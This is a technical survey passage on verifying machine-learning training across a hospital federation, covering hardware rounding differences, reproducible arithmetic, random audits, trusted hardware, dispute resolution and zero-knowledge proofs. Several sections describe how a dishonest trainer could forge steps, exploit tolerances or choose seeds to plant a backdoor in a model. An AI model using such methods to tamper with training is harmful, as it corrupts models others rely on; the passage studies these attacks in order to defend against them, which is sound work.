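Rounding errors grow when numbers have fewer digits. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding 65504, −65504 and 1 in 16-bit arithmetic. The result is 1 if the first two numbers are added first, but 0 if the last two are, because the format can't hold −65503 and rounds it to −65504.

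Training involves enormous numbers of long sums, and GPUs compute them in parallel. A chip divides a sum among thousands of threads, each thread adds up its share, and the chip combines the partial totals. Chips with different numbers of units divide the work differently, so they add in different orders. There are other causes too:

- Some machines compute a·b + c in one instruction that rounds once, while others multiply, round, add and round again. In double precision, 0.1·10 − 1 is 0 with two roundings and about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ with one.
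- Apple GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero. NVIDIA GPUs and ordinary processors keep them by default.
- Matrix units round in ways that the manufacturer doesn't fully document. Badash and colleagues multiplied the same two short vectors on two NVIDIA GPUs and got 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100.

Software often has a "deterministic" setting, but it doesn't guarantee matching bits across different hardware. Donaghy and colleagues call a computation deterministic if it gives the same result each time on the same machine, and reproducible if it gives the same bits on different kinds of hardware. Not everyone uses the terms this way. AMD's GPU guide, *Determinism and reproducibility*, calls a run reproducible if it repeats on the same hardware and software. According to Yang and colleagues, the deterministic mode of PyTorch, a widely used training framework, covers only one release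 on one platform. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) used the same software version, seed and deterministic settings on three types of NVIDIA GPU, and the trained weights still diverged.

### Fixing the order of operations

The direct remedy is to make every machine add in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) does this with a library called RepOps, as part of a procedure for settling disputes between hired trainers. Each entry of a matrix product is a separate sum, so a GPU can compute many entries at once in any order. Within each entry, RepOps adds the terms from first to last. This preserves much of the parallelism, but it relies on the hardware following a common standard for each individual operation. The 2025 version therefore supported only 32-bit numbers, for which compliance is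 widespread, and ran on one GPU at a time.

Donaghy and colleagues, also at Gensyn, extended RepOps to 8-bit training on 48 GPUs and made the GPUs combine their results in a fixed order. Where machines behave differently, RepOps adopts the behaviour of the least capable one. For instance, it replaces extremely small numbers with zero on every machine because Apple's GPUs do so. It also does every multiplication and the addition that follows as separate steps. Anyone can then repeat a training step on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor and expect the same bits.

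Reproducible training is considerably slower, and choosing a number format to limit the slowdown affected the model itself. Donaghy and colleagues trained with 8-bit numbers because reproducible 16-bit training would have taken about 1.6 times as long. After 400 billion tokens (word fragments) of text, the 8-bit model's training error was around 2.6 nats (the unit of this error), about 0.2 nats worse than that of an ordinary 16-bit version.

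### Rounding away the differences

In the method of Srivastava and colleagues, the trainer and the verifier both compute with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer of the network, without changing the order of operations. The rounding usually removes the digits in which their results differ, but not always.

Suppose the agreed precision is one decimal place. The trainer's machine gets 0.3499 and the verifier's gets 0.3501, so one rounds to 0.3 and the other to 0.4, and everything computed afterwards differs. To prevent this, the trainer records "down" in a log, and the verifier follows the log and also gets 0.3. Logging every rounding direction would cause other errors. If the trainer gets 0.3001 and the verifier 0.2999, both should round to 0.3, but a verifier following a logged "down" would get 0.2. The trainer therefore logs a direction only when a result is far enough from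 its rounded value, towards the midpoint between two allowed values.

With this log, training matched exactly between every pair of three GPU models, both for ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The log took about 20 megabytes per training step for GPT-2 and over 90 for ResNet-50. The verifier needed only 20 to 25 of the logged directions in each step, but nobody knew in advance which ones.

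Arun and colleagues object that nothing guarantees that the discrepancies will stay within the extra digits. A trainer who knows the verifier's GPU could also cheat by finding the close calls and choosing the rounding direction logged for each. Twenty close calls allow about a million outcomes. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this is not enough freedom to plant an arbitrary backdoor, since every outcome still comes from the agreed data and settings, but they leave open what a determined trainer could achieve.

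### Whole numbers and exact sums

Adding whole numbers in any order gives the same result, as long as no total exceeds what the computer can hold. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact for training with 4-bit numbers. Each group of 32 numbers shares one scale, a power of two, and each number is that scale multiplied by 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6. Doubling these multipliers gives whole numbers from −12 to 12, so the product of two is at most 144 in size.

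32-bit floating point stores every whole number up to 2²⁴, about 16.8 million, exactly. If the absolute values of the products in a sum add up to less than that, no partial sum needs rounding, regardless of the order in which the products are added. When all the products share one scale, over 116,000 of them always fit. Different scales produce larger whole numbers, so the software computes an upper bound on the total and recalculates the sum exactly if the bound is too high. In a 200-step run on web text, 99.2% of matrix-product entries fit without special treatment.

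| Remedy | Test | Running time, as a multiple of that work's own baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, 32-bit (Arun and colleagues) | Language model with 1 billion weights, on an A100 and on an older T4 GPU | 1.67 and 4.74 |
| Fixed order, 32-bit (Arun and colleagues) | Language model with 66 million weights, on the same GPUs | 4.12 and 3.58 |
| Fixed order, 8-bit (Donaghy and colleagues) | Language model with 1.6 billion weights, on 8 and on 48 GPUs | 6.8 and 5.2 |
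| Higher precision and a rounding log (Srivastava and colleagues) | ResNet-50 and GPT-2 | 1.2–1.4 for the trainer, 1.3–1.7 for the verifier |
| Exact sums, 4-bit (Rhyner and colleagues) | Language models with 8 to 14 billion weights | 1.12–1.77 |

The rows aren't directly comparable because Donaghy and colleagues measure against well-optimised PyTorch, while Rhyner and colleagues measure against an inexact version of their own program. Still, the newest approach is fast and gives the same result whatever the order of the sums, so it looks like the most promising for large models that already use 4-bit numbers.

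### Fixed-point encoding

Another reason cryptographic proofs have long tended to use whole numbers is that most proof systems do arithmetic modulo a large prime, and imitating floating-point rounding inside them takes a lot of computation. Some newer systems prove native floating-point training, but the usual approach is fixed-point encoding, which multiplies every real number by a fixed scale and rounds the result to a whole number. With a scale of 1,000, the weight 1.233 becomes 1,233.

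This makes the arithmetic exact and portable, but only by changing the agreed algorithm. In round two, hospital A's step is 0.1 × 1.767 = 0.1767. Rounding to the nearest thousandth gives a new weight of 1.410, while dropping the extra digits gives 1.409, so the specification has to include the rounding rule. With nearest rounding and a learning rate of 0.1, any gradient smaller than 0.005 produces a step of zero, so learning can stall where floating-point training would continue. A finer scale reduces this problem but makes the numbers larger, and a number that exceeds the prime wraps around to a wrong value. Srivastava and colleagues add that proof systems often replace curved functions with approximations, which can make the model worse.

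Once the hospitals adopt such a rule, a proof shows that the fixed-point training was correct, but not that ordinary training would have produced the same weights. An honest hospital that trains with a standard floating-point library and encodes only the final answer will still fail the check.

### Accepting small differences

The easiest remedy is for the verifier to repeat the computation and accept any update within some tolerance of its own result. This suits the "same rule" meaning and works with unmodified software.

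A cheater can shift its result by the full tolerance in every round. Suppose the hospitals accept differences up to 0.01, and in each round C trains honestly and then adds 0.01. Every check passes, but the global weight settles at 2.183 instead of 2.167, because the shifts accumulate until the other hospitals' training balances them. In a model with millions of weights, C can choose a separate shift for each one.

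Badash and colleagues criticise methods that treat hardware differences as small enough to ignore, because these methods offer no formal guarantee against someone who deliberately exploits the allowed difference. Several research groups have already shown how to forge the evidence in an earlier scheme, proof-of-learning, which compared the trainer's saved weights with a recomputation and allowed for hardware error. Tolerances can also miss honest mistakes. Rhyner and colleagues note that programmers test new GPU routines against a reference within a tolerance, which could let many incorrect routines pass.

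A verifier that accepts results within a tolerance also can't check them by comparing hashes. It needs the numbers themselves, which for GPT-2 take up 2.78 gigabytes per saved step under proof-of-learning. A hospital that wants to keep its update secret can't simply hand it over.

### Two honest hospitals with different GPUs

Suppose hospital A trains on NVIDIA hardware and hospital B on AMD. Their updates don't need to match because they have different data. But if someone checks B's work by repeating it on an NVIDIA GPU, and the specification requires identical bits but not the same hardware, B fails even though it did everything right.

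Rhyner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model on both brands with the vendors' own 4-bit matrix routines, the same starting weights and the same data. The model's error differed between them from the first step. The median difference was 0.75% on web text and 1.19% on program code, and the largest was 20%. A tolerance wide enough to cover such a gap would exclude very little. With the researchers' exact method, the errors, weights and the rest of the training state matched bit for bit on both brands.

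That guarantee covers the sums but requires every other operation to behave identically. The test lasted 200 steps. The method is also specific to low-precision formats, which matters for hospitals. A federation that trains in 32-bit could use RepOps instead, although the published tests of RepOps cover CPUs and NVIDIA and Apple GPUs, not AMD GPUs.

Alternatively, the specification can let each hospital register its GPU model before training and define the correct bits relative to that model. A hospital that named its GPU afterwards could choose whichever result it preferred. The verifier then needs the same GPU or software that reproduces its arithmetic. Badash and colleagues worked out how the matrix units of several NVIDIA GPUs add and round, and wrote a program that does the same on an ordinary processor. Its results matched the hardware's for all 100,000 random products of small matrices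 they tested. This approach adds no computation to training, but the program covers only matrix multiplication on NVIDIA GPUs, so a verifier couldn't yet use it to repeat a whole training step.

### A library patch in mid-run

Suppose that after round 40 a supplier releases a security fix for one of the pinned libraries. If the specification allows only the original image, the hospitals must either keep running software with a known vulnerability or break their agreement. If B's computers install the fix automatically, B's later updates may fail the check even though B did nothing wrong. *MHub.ai* notes that many developers deliberately allow automatic library updates.

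The members can avoid both outcomes by turning off automatic updates and numbering the versions of the specification. When they change the image, they sign a transcript entry that gives the new image's hash and the first round it applies to. If that is round 41, a verifier uses the old image for rounds 1 to 40 and the new one after that. Someone has to keep the old image, because published images can disappear. Malka and colleagues looked for 3,620 images that projects had published in 2023 and found that 2,079 were no longer available.

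The members may also want to know whether the patch changes the arithmetic at all. Yang and colleagues wrote a checker that examines two compiled GPU programs and decides, without running them, whether they always give the same bits. It may report a difference between programs that always match, but it should never declare two different programs equal. A simpler test is to repeat an earlier round with both images, though matching results are evidence only about that round, since the two versions might differ on other inputs. If the results differ, a step-by-step comparison can locate the cause. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues use bitwise comparison this way in *OpGuard* to debug large training runs, where a fault can corrupt results and go unnoticed until much later.

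When a patch repairs a wrong calculation after round 40, rounds 1 to 40 still match the old specification exactly, so nobody cheated, but their results don't follow the mathematical rule the hospitals intended. Bit-matching can't determine whether to repeat those rounds, so the members must decide.

### Noise that is random yet checkable

Privacy noise must be unpredictable, but it can still match to the bit because computers normally generate "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a short random seed. Someone who has the seed can repeat the noise exactly, and someone who doesn't can't distinguish it from real randomness.

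Sharing a seed isn't enough to make two machines agree. Donaghy and colleagues note that each platform has its own generator, so the same seed produces different random numbers on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA chip and an Apple chip. Srivastava and colleagues found that a standard PyTorch generator could give varying results for long inputs even with a fixed seed. Donaghy and colleagues use a *counter-based* generator, which computes the i-th random number directly from the seed and i, so the result doesn't depend on how many threads share the work or the order in which they run.

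The other members must not know the seed, or they could subtract the noise and recover the original update. But C must not be free to choose the seed either, because it could try thousands after training and keep the one whose noise pushes the model in the direction it wants.

One solution is to derive C's noise from both a secret and a public random number. Before training, C commits to a secret value. The members then publish a fresh random number, and C's seed is the hash of the secret, the public number and the round number. C couldn't predict the public number when it committed, and the others don't know the secret. If the resulting noise is −0.02 and honest training gives 1.1, the only update C can justify is 1.08, so it can no longer explain 2.0 as "1.1 plus noise".

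A *verifiable random function* serves a similar purpose for many rounds. C holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key before the run. For any input, such as the run, the round and a fresh public number combined, the secret key produces exactly one output and a proof that the output is correct. The output looks random to anyone without the secret key or the proof, so C can use it as the seed.

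Someone must still check that C used the noise correctly, but anyone who does this by repeating the calculation needs the seed, which exposes the unprotected update. C can reveal the seed to a trusted auditor, prove in zero knowledge that the noise follows from the seed, or have protected hardware generate the noise.

Starting weights and the order of examples don't need secrecy, so their seed can be public, but it still matters who chose it. In the attack described by Goldwasser and colleagues, a dishonest trainer plants a backdoor by controlling only the random numbers, and a counter-based generator would reproduce such numbers from a badly chosen seed. To choose the seed together, the three hospitals can each commit to a random number, then reveal all three and hash them together. One honest hospital is enough to make the seed unpredictable at the time of commitment. The last hospital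 to reveal can still work out the seed first and refuse to open its commitment if it dislikes the result, so the hospitals should agree beforehand on what happens then. For example, they could agree that the run stops and the transcript records which hospital refused.

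## Checking by recomputation

The most direct way to check hospital A's update is to repeat the training. The verifier takes the global model, A's data, the pinned software and the random seeds, reruns every step and compares the result with what A submitted. If the members have agreed on arithmetic that gives the same bits everywhere, the verifier can compare a single hash of each result. Recomputation needs no cryptographic proof and works for any model the verifier has the hardware to train.

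Checking a client's work by recomputation requires a second training run. A server that repeats the work of all its clients does as much training as the whole federation. If each of the three hospitals repeats the work of the other two, they do nine training runs per round instead of three. A federation of 100 members that did the same would do 10,000 instead of 100.

A verifier can save work by recomputing only a random sample of steps, at the risk of missing some cheating. Alternatively, two parties can each do the whole computation, and a referee with very little computing power can settle any disagreement between them by recomputing a single operation.

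### Auditing a random sample

An audit works only if the trainer can't change its account of the training run afterwards. After every step, the trainer publishes a commitment to the current weights. The verifier then picks steps at random. For each one, the trainer reveals the weights before and after the step and the data it used. The verifier checks these against the commitments, repeats the step and compares the result with the revealed weights.

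Suppose a cheater corrupts a fraction f of the steps. If the verifier checks m steps picked independently at random, they are all uncorrupted with probability (1 − f)^m, so the verifier catches the cheater with probability 1 − (1 − f)^m.

| Share of bad steps | Chance that 60 audits catch the cheater | Audits needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% | 5 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
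| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

Auditing sixty randomly chosen steps gives about a 95% chance of catching a trainer that corrupts 5% of its steps, whether the run has a thousand steps or a million. Audits are therefore very effective against a hospital that skips steps to save money, because it has to skip a large share of them to save much.

Random audits are weak against rare cheating. If one step in a 1,000-step run is bad, a verifier must recompute 950 steps to have a 95% chance of finding it. A fixed number of audits also becomes less effective as runs grow, if the cheater needs only a fixed number of bad steps. With 100 bad steps in a million, 60 audits have about a 0.6% chance of catching any. Auditing each step independently with a fixed probability p avoids this, since the chance of catching at least one of M bad steps is then 1 − (1 − p)^M for a run of any length. With p = 1% and 100 bad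 steps, that chance is 63%.

Penalties can make up for a low chance of detection. *OPFL* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes auditing federated clients, who each put down a deposit and lose it if they fail. In its example, a client skips 100 of its 1,000 rounds. With a 1% audit rate, a deposit of 1.76 times the value of the saved computation makes skipping unprofitable on average. With a 10% rate, 1.11 times is enough. The calculation assumes a 1% chance that an honest client fails by mistake.

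The same formula yields no deposit large enough to deter a client that corrupts a single round. At a 1% audit rate, the federation catches that client 1% of the time, no more often than it may punish an honest one. Su and colleagues also point out that the benefit of malicious behaviour can be hard to value.

### Whether one bad step can do harm

In an ordinary training run, one bad step can do unlimited harm. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a cheater who fakes one step's result can continue from any weights it likes. Suppose hospital C's round has 1,000 steps. C does 999 of them correctly, then reports the weights of a backdoored model it prepared elsewhere as the result of the last one. Auditing 60 random steps misses the fake one 94% of the time.

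The specification can reduce the danger by limiting the size of a step. Many training rules *clip* gradients, which means shrinking any gradient longer than a set limit to that limit. If the hospitals clip at 2 and use a learning rate of 0.1, no step may move the weight by more than 0.2. Checking this takes far less work than repeating the step, so a verifier that receives every gradient can check every step. C would then need many bad steps to move the weight far, and random audits would be likely to catch at least one of them.

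*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu et al., 2026) measures what a trainer can achieve with a few bad steps under such a limit. The trainer is a company that has promised to add noise for differential privacy but would get a more accurate model without it. It secretly trains a second model without noise and, on a few well-chosen steps, submits forged gradients that pull the official model towards the secret one. Forging 50 steps (1% of the run on an image task and less on the language tasks) improved the official model by less than one point on five of six tasks and by 2.3 points on the sixth. The forged steps also didn't make it measurably easier to work out from the finished models which records had been in the training data.

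The privacy loss ε limits how much a model can reveal about any one record. Ge and colleagues prove that if a trainer forges M of T steps on a dataset of N records, ε can grow in the worst case by a factor of about √(1 + (M/T)(4N² − 1)). For one forged step in 10,000 and 10,000 records, the factor is about 200, which leaves practically no privacy guarantee.

That worst case requires a forged step designed around one person's record. Ge and colleagues argue that a company that wants accuracy has no reason to forge one. That seems right, but the argument depends on the company's motives and doesn't cover an employee who wants the model to leak a particular patient's data.

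### Proof-of-learning and the rounding problem

Jia and colleagues published proof-of-learning, an early scheme for auditing training, in 2021. The verifier recomputed only the stretches of training in which the weights had changed most, on the assumption that honest training usually changes them a little at a time. The verifier then compared the results with the saved weights, allowing for hardware error.

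Srivastava and colleagues cite three papers from 2022 and 2023 that broke the scheme, and blame its allowance for hardware differences. The choice of which stretches to check was also a weakness, because a cheater who knows that the verifier checks the largest changes can keep the forged changes small.

In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a different test, which relies on models briefly memorising the examples they have just seen. *Verde Verification System In Production*, a post by Gensyn, which developed RepOps, describes both schemes as heuristics that miss small manipulations, such as a few added backdoor examples.

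Newer designs replaced the weak parts of earlier ones. Srivastava and colleagues removed the need for a tolerance by making the trainer's and verifier's results match bit for bit. Ge and colleagues kept a tolerance, but they check steps at random and keep a running record of the differences they allow. Their design uses a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose code the machine's owner can't alter unnoticed. The TEE is in the computer's main processor, while ordinary, untrusted GPUs do the heavy computation.

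1. The GPU computes a gradient for each example, clips it, averages the results and commits to the average.
2. The TEE stops the run if the average is longer than the clipping limit allows.
3. The TEE secretly draws a random number and, with a probability of 10%, repeats the GPU's calculation.
4. If the two results differ only slightly, the TEE adds the difference to a running total and stops the run once the total exceeds a fixed budget.
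5. If they differ more, the TEE repeats the calculation in 64-bit arithmetic. It stops the run if the GPU's result is still too far off, and otherwise counts the step as doubtful. It allows only a fixed number of doubtful steps.
6. The TEE adds the privacy noise and updates the weights.

Under a plain tolerance, a cheater can add 0.01 in every round without consequences. With a budget, each small deviation that the TEE happens to check uses up part of it. A trainer that fully forges 40 steps has a 98.5% chance of being caught. Small deviations can still add up, but except with a probability of at most 5%, their total in an accepted run stays below a bound of 2.5 to 9.5 times the clipping limit, depending on the model.

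On language-model tasks, this took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than ordinary training with privacy noise. Running all the training inside the TEE took 8 to 9.2 times as long. The budgets are specific to one combination of GPU and processor, so a hospital that bought a new type of GPU would have to recalibrate them with honest runs.

### Auditing on the trainer's own machine

In the system of Ge and colleagues, an outside verifier checks a certificate from the TEE without repeating any of the computation. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, produce a similar certificate without special hardware. A checking program runs alongside the training and writes a signed record of each step, with a fingerprint of the weights before and after, a hash of the optimiser state (the running averages that many training rules keep) and a hash of the data.

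After recording a step, the checking program computes a pseudorandom number from the record to decide whether to replay that step. The trainer can't predict the result, so it can't cheat only on steps that won't be replayed. In the main tests, the program replayed about 1% of steps. A trainer might also restart a run repeatedly until none of its bad steps were replayed. To prevent this, the program generates a new random number for each run, and the verifier allows only one attempt per number and treats an abandoned run as a failure.

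Hashing billions of weights after each step would take too long, so the program first multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much smaller matrix and hashes the product. Some changes to the weights leave this product the same. Liu and Sharma prove that such a change almost certainly has to alter many weights, so checking a few individual weights is likely to find it.

The outside verifier checks that:

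- the signatures are valid
- each step starts from the fingerprint with which the previous step ended
- the program chose its replays by the agreed rule
- the published weights have a fingerprint that appears in the certificate.

To check the training, the verifier needs the starting state, the final weights and the certificate, which it can read as a stream without storing all of it. On a language model with 2 billion weights spread over two GPUs, the system added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use.

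At a 1% replay rate, the program misses a single bad step 99% of the time. The bigger concern is that the program runs on a computer the trainer controls. The security proof assumes a cryptographically secure way to attest the program. The fast version relies on obfuscation instead, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't copy, imitate or alter the obfuscated code. That assumption is probably reasonable for their public leaderboard of research models, but a hospital with a strong motive to cheat could study the program indefinitely.

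### Settling a dispute

A customer who pays two companies to do the same computation can compare their answers. If the answers differ, a referee has to find out who is wrong without repeating the whole computation. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum called this *refereed delegation* in a 2013 paper. It works because two computations that start the same but end differently must first differ at some step.

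Suppose hospital A has no GPUs and rents two machines from different companies to take eight training steps on its data point (1, 3). The second machine makes a mistake in step 6 and then continues correctly.

| After step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 1.000 | 1.200 | 1.380 | 1.542 | 1.688 | 1.819 | 1.937 | 2.043 | 2.139 |
| Machine 2 | 1.000 | 1.200 | 1.380 | 1.542 | 1.688 | 1.819 | 2.000 | 2.100 | 2.190 |

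Both companies commit to all their values, and A acts as referee. The machines agree at step 0 and differ at step 8, so A asks for step 4, where they agree. It then asks for step 6, where they differ, and step 5, where they agree. A therefore recomputes only step 6 from the agreed value at step 5, gets 1.819 − 0.1·(1.819 − 3) = 1.937, and rejects the second machine's answer.

Each question halves the interval, so finding the disputed step takes three questions for eight steps and 20 for a million, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. In practice, the machines send hashes of their values, and the referee needs the actual values only for the disputed step.

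Srivastava and colleagues use this search to check auditors' accusations as well as trainers' work. An auditor who accuses a trainer has to show a judge the exact point where their computations diverge, and a trainer who does not answer the questions in time fails the audit. With several auditors, one honest auditor is enough to detect a cheating trainer, but that auditor has to repeat the entire run.

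### Verde's two levels

A single training step can be too large for the referee to repeat. Verde, a system by Arun and colleagues, therefore searches first for the disputed training step and then for the disputed operation within it.

To find the step where their runs diverge, the two trainers save checkpoints at, say, 20 points during training. If their final results differ, each sends the referee all its checkpoint hashes at once, which is more efficient than halving when there are fewer than 100 hashes. The referee finds the first checkpoint where they disagree, and the trainers rerun only the stretch before it, saving 20 finer checkpoints. They repeat this until the stretch is a single step. The reruns add up to 1/20 + 1/20² + …, or under 6% of the original training. Saving 100 checkpoints reduces this to about 1%, but for a model with 8 billion weights, it takes a few terabytes of storage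 instead of a few hundred gigabytes.

For the search within the step, each trainer lists its operations, such as matrix products, in an agreed order. Each entry gives the operation, the source of its inputs, and hashes of the inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first entry that differs and then does one of three things.

- If the trainers disagree about which operation comes next, the referee looks at the agreed model.
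- If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it to the starting checkpoint or to an earlier entry on which both lists agree.
- If they agree on the inputs but not on the output, the referee carries out that one operation.

The checkpoint hashes from the first search are the roots of Merkle trees built from these lists, so a trainer can't change its account between the two searches. Recomputing one operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

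If at least one provider is honest, the referee always accepts the correct result and identifies every provider that gave a different one. If all are dishonest, the referee accepts a wrong result, and if they agree on the same wrong result there is no dispute. Arun and colleagues therefore want providers that are unlikely to collude or to share a fault, as they might if they used the same data centre.

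Two honest providers must also get identical bits, or they would end up in a dispute. RepOps ensures this, but it made multiplying large matrices 30% to 60% slower, and fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights took 2.26 times as long. Since both providers do all the work, training a model with 1 billion weights on A100 GPUs takes about 3.3 times the computation of a single ordinary run. By comparison, Arun and colleagues estimate that a cryptographic proof would take at least 10,000 times the original work.

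Gensyn has since put Verde into production in Judge, its system for producing verdicts from AI models that others can check. The company also describes a cheaper variant for training that combines disputes with random audits. One provider trains the model, and a second repeats one randomly chosen stretch of the training between checkpoints. If the trainer corrupted one stretch out of 20, the second provider has a 5% chance of catching it, so the penalty must be far larger than the payment for the job to deter cheating.

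### Recomputing a step without seeing the data

The designs differ in what the final verifier has to do and in who needs the training data.

| Design | Who recomputes, and how much | What the final verifier stores and checks | Who needs the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | An auditor, everything | Checkpoint hashes, and at most the disputed stretch | The trainer, the auditor and, in a dispute, the judge |
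| Arun and colleagues | A second provider, everything | Hashes, and one operation in a dispute | Both providers and the referee |
| Ge and colleagues | A TEE in the trainer's machine, 10% of steps | A certificate | The trainer's machine |
| Liu and Sharma | A program on the trainer's machine, about 1% of steps | The certificate, starting state and final weights | The trainer's machine |

In a federation, the requirements in the last column rule out many of these checks. To repeat hospital A's first step, a verifier needs A's data point (1, 3). If A trains on batches of 32 patient records, an audit of 60 steps exposes up to 1,920 records, and auditing more steps exposes more. Disputes are even harder to arrange because they need a second party that has done the same computation, and only A has A's data.

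One answer is an auditor inside the hospital. After A has committed to its training, the other members choose which training steps to check, and A's internal audit department repeats them and signs the result. No records leave the building. This should work well against bugs, misconfigured software and a research team that cuts corners without management's knowledge. It is much weaker against the hospital itself, which employs the auditor. An outside auditor who works on the hospital's premises under a confidentiality agreement is more independent, but must bring a trustworthy computer. The outside auditor must also check the records against A's published commitment, because A could otherwise show them different data from the data it trained on. The other hospitals still have to trust the auditor's result, as Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge of their own scheme.

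Another option is to recompute inside a TEE, so that the machine's owner can't read the data. Rizzini and colleagues describe a 2024 system by Li and colleagues in which the server retrains a random sample of each client's epochs (passes over the data). The server's TEE does the non-linear operations and sends the linear ones, such as matrix products, to an ordinary GPU. If the retrained result matches the client's update, the server accepts the update. The clients need no special hardware, and the method is more than 13 times as fast as earlier ones that retrained samples in a TEE. Checking took 21.4 seconds for VGG19, an image classifier, on a standard set of small images.

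Spreading the work over several TEEs can save more time. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which is about customers who want to check a company's fine-tuning, the verifier divides the recorded blocks of training among many TEEs. Each TEE checks the hashes of the recorded data, then accepts the recomputed numbers if they fall within a tolerance.

Using a TEE at the server means patient records have to leave the hospital. They travel encrypted, but hospitals often join a federation because they can't hand over their records. Anyone who broke into the server's TEE would also get data from every member, and Rizzini and colleagues note that published attacks often weaken the isolation. Sampling whole epochs can also miss corrupted ones. If a client trains for five epochs and the server repeats one, a single corrupted epoch goes undetected four times out of five.

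Each hospital could instead run its own TEE, using a design that Ge and colleagues wrote for a single company, and send the other members a certificate with its update. The records would stay where they are, though every member would need a suitable processor. *Training Witnesses* needs no such processor, but its certificates let a verifier test whether a particular piece of data was in the training set. This helps catch researchers who train on their test questions. For a hospital it would be a privacy breach, because someone who knew or guessed the contents of a patient's record could find out whether the hospital had used it.

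Su and colleagues avoid both the trusted auditor and the trusted hardware by using *secure multi-party computation*. The client splits each number into random-looking pieces (3 might become 8, −9 and 4) and gives them to different members of a committee. The members use the pieces to check every gradient against the client's commitment and to repeat a random sample of the steps. They reveal only whether the client passed.

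The committee's arithmetic doesn't match a GPU's, so this method needs a tolerance. Su and colleagues first measure the differences on 100 honest calibration steps, then compare each checked step's whole pattern of differences with that record. In tests where the committee checked every step, no attack succeeded, including one by an attacker who knew the rule, and no honest step failed the check. With only 20 calibration steps, up to 32% of honest steps failed. They don't claim that the comparison would stop every possible attack.

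For five clients training a network of about 62,000 weights for 1,000 rounds, auditing 1% of the steps took an estimated 19 seconds, compared with 32 minutes for repeating all of them in this way. These figures exclude communication between the committee members, which often takes up much of the running time of such protocols, and each client processed only one example per round.

The records also stay secret only if the members follow the protocol and no more than a fixed number of them pool their pieces. Su and colleagues leave open who should sit on the committee. With three hospitals, a committee of three would have to include either an outsider or the hospital under audit.

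## Checking by cryptographic proof of training

With a cryptographic proof, hospital A does all the extra work itself, and its records stay private. Recomputation, by contrast, needs a second person, machine or trusted program to repeat some of A's training on those records. But proofs are slow to produce. In published measurements, proving a training step took from about a hundred to more than ten thousand times as long as the step itself.

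Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, gave the idea a formal definition. The prover publishes commitments to a dataset and a model, then proves that the stated algorithm, run on that dataset, produces that model. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, write this as a relation. The statement is a pair of commitments, C_M and C_D. The private input is the model M, the dataset D and two random numbers r and ρ. The relation holds if:

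- C_M = Com(M; r)
- C_D = Com(D; ρ)
- M = Train(D)

The first two lines are routine cryptography. The third is hard because the prover has to translate the whole training algorithm into equations that a proof system can handle, a step called *arithmetisation*.

### Hospital A's step as equations

Because most proof systems work modulo a large prime, the prover first applies a fixed-point encoding. With a scale of 10, the starting weight 1.0 becomes 10 and the correct new weight 1.2 becomes 12. Let W be the old scaled weight and W′ the new one. Multiplying the training rule w′ = w − 0.1·(wx − y)·x by 100 gives

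10W′ = 10W − (Wx − 10y)·x

The prover splits this into small equations and names each intermediate result.

| Equation | With A's data point (1, 3) |
|---|---|
| p = W·x | 10 = 10·1 |
| e = p − 10y | −20 = 10 − 30 |
| g = e·x | −20 = −20·1 |
| 10W′ + r = 10W − g | 10·12 + 0 = 100 + 20 |

W and W′ are public, and A keeps the other values secret. A also proves that x and y are the numbers inside its commitment c_A.

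The remainder r is needed because division by 10 rarely gives a whole number. In round two, the global weight 1.233 becomes 12, and the right-hand side of the last equation is 120 + 18 = 138. A therefore rounds the new weight to 14 and sets r to −2. A must also prove that r lies between −5 and 4. Without this *range check*, A could claim a new weight of 20 with a remainder of −62, and all four equations would still hold.

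Arithmetic modulo a prime can also let a prover cheat, because large numbers wrap around. If the prime were only 101, the 120 in round one would count as 19. A could then claim a new weight of 2 with a remainder of −1, since 10·2 − 1 = 19, and pass both the equation and the range check. Real systems use much larger primes, but a prover who can choose huge intermediate values can still make them wrap around. Melissaris and colleagues warn that this weakness can affect proofs about machine learning in general, and they prevent it with range checks throughout the computation.

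Software can also fail to connect the equations to what they are supposed to describe. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, tested a modified public version of a prover for language models. The checker still accepted the proof after they altered the model's weights, because the code did not tie the weights to the claim. Members of a federation therefore have to review both the equations and the code before relying on a valid proof.

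### Proving the equations without showing the numbers

A commits to its intermediate values and answers a few random questions about them. If A listed the values, it would reveal its data, and the verifier would have to redo the arithmetic.

The main tool for matrix products is *sumcheck*, a protocol from the early 1990s. Unlike Freivalds' test, it doesn't require the verifier to see the matrices. In the earlier example, the row (1, 2) and the column (5, 7) give one entry of the product KL, 1·5 + 2·7 = 19.

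1. The prover draws a straight line through each pair of numbers. The line k(t) = 1 + t gives 1 at t = 0 and 2 at t = 1, and l(t) = 5 + 2t gives 5 and 7.
2. It sends the product of the two lines, h(t) = 5 + 7t + 2t².
3. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 5 + 14 = 19.
4. The verifier picks a random number, say 3, and checks that h(3) = 44 equals k(3)·l(3) = 4·11.

A prover who claimed 20 would have to send a different polynomial in the second step. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at at most two points, so comparing them at a random point from a large range almost certainly exposes the lie.

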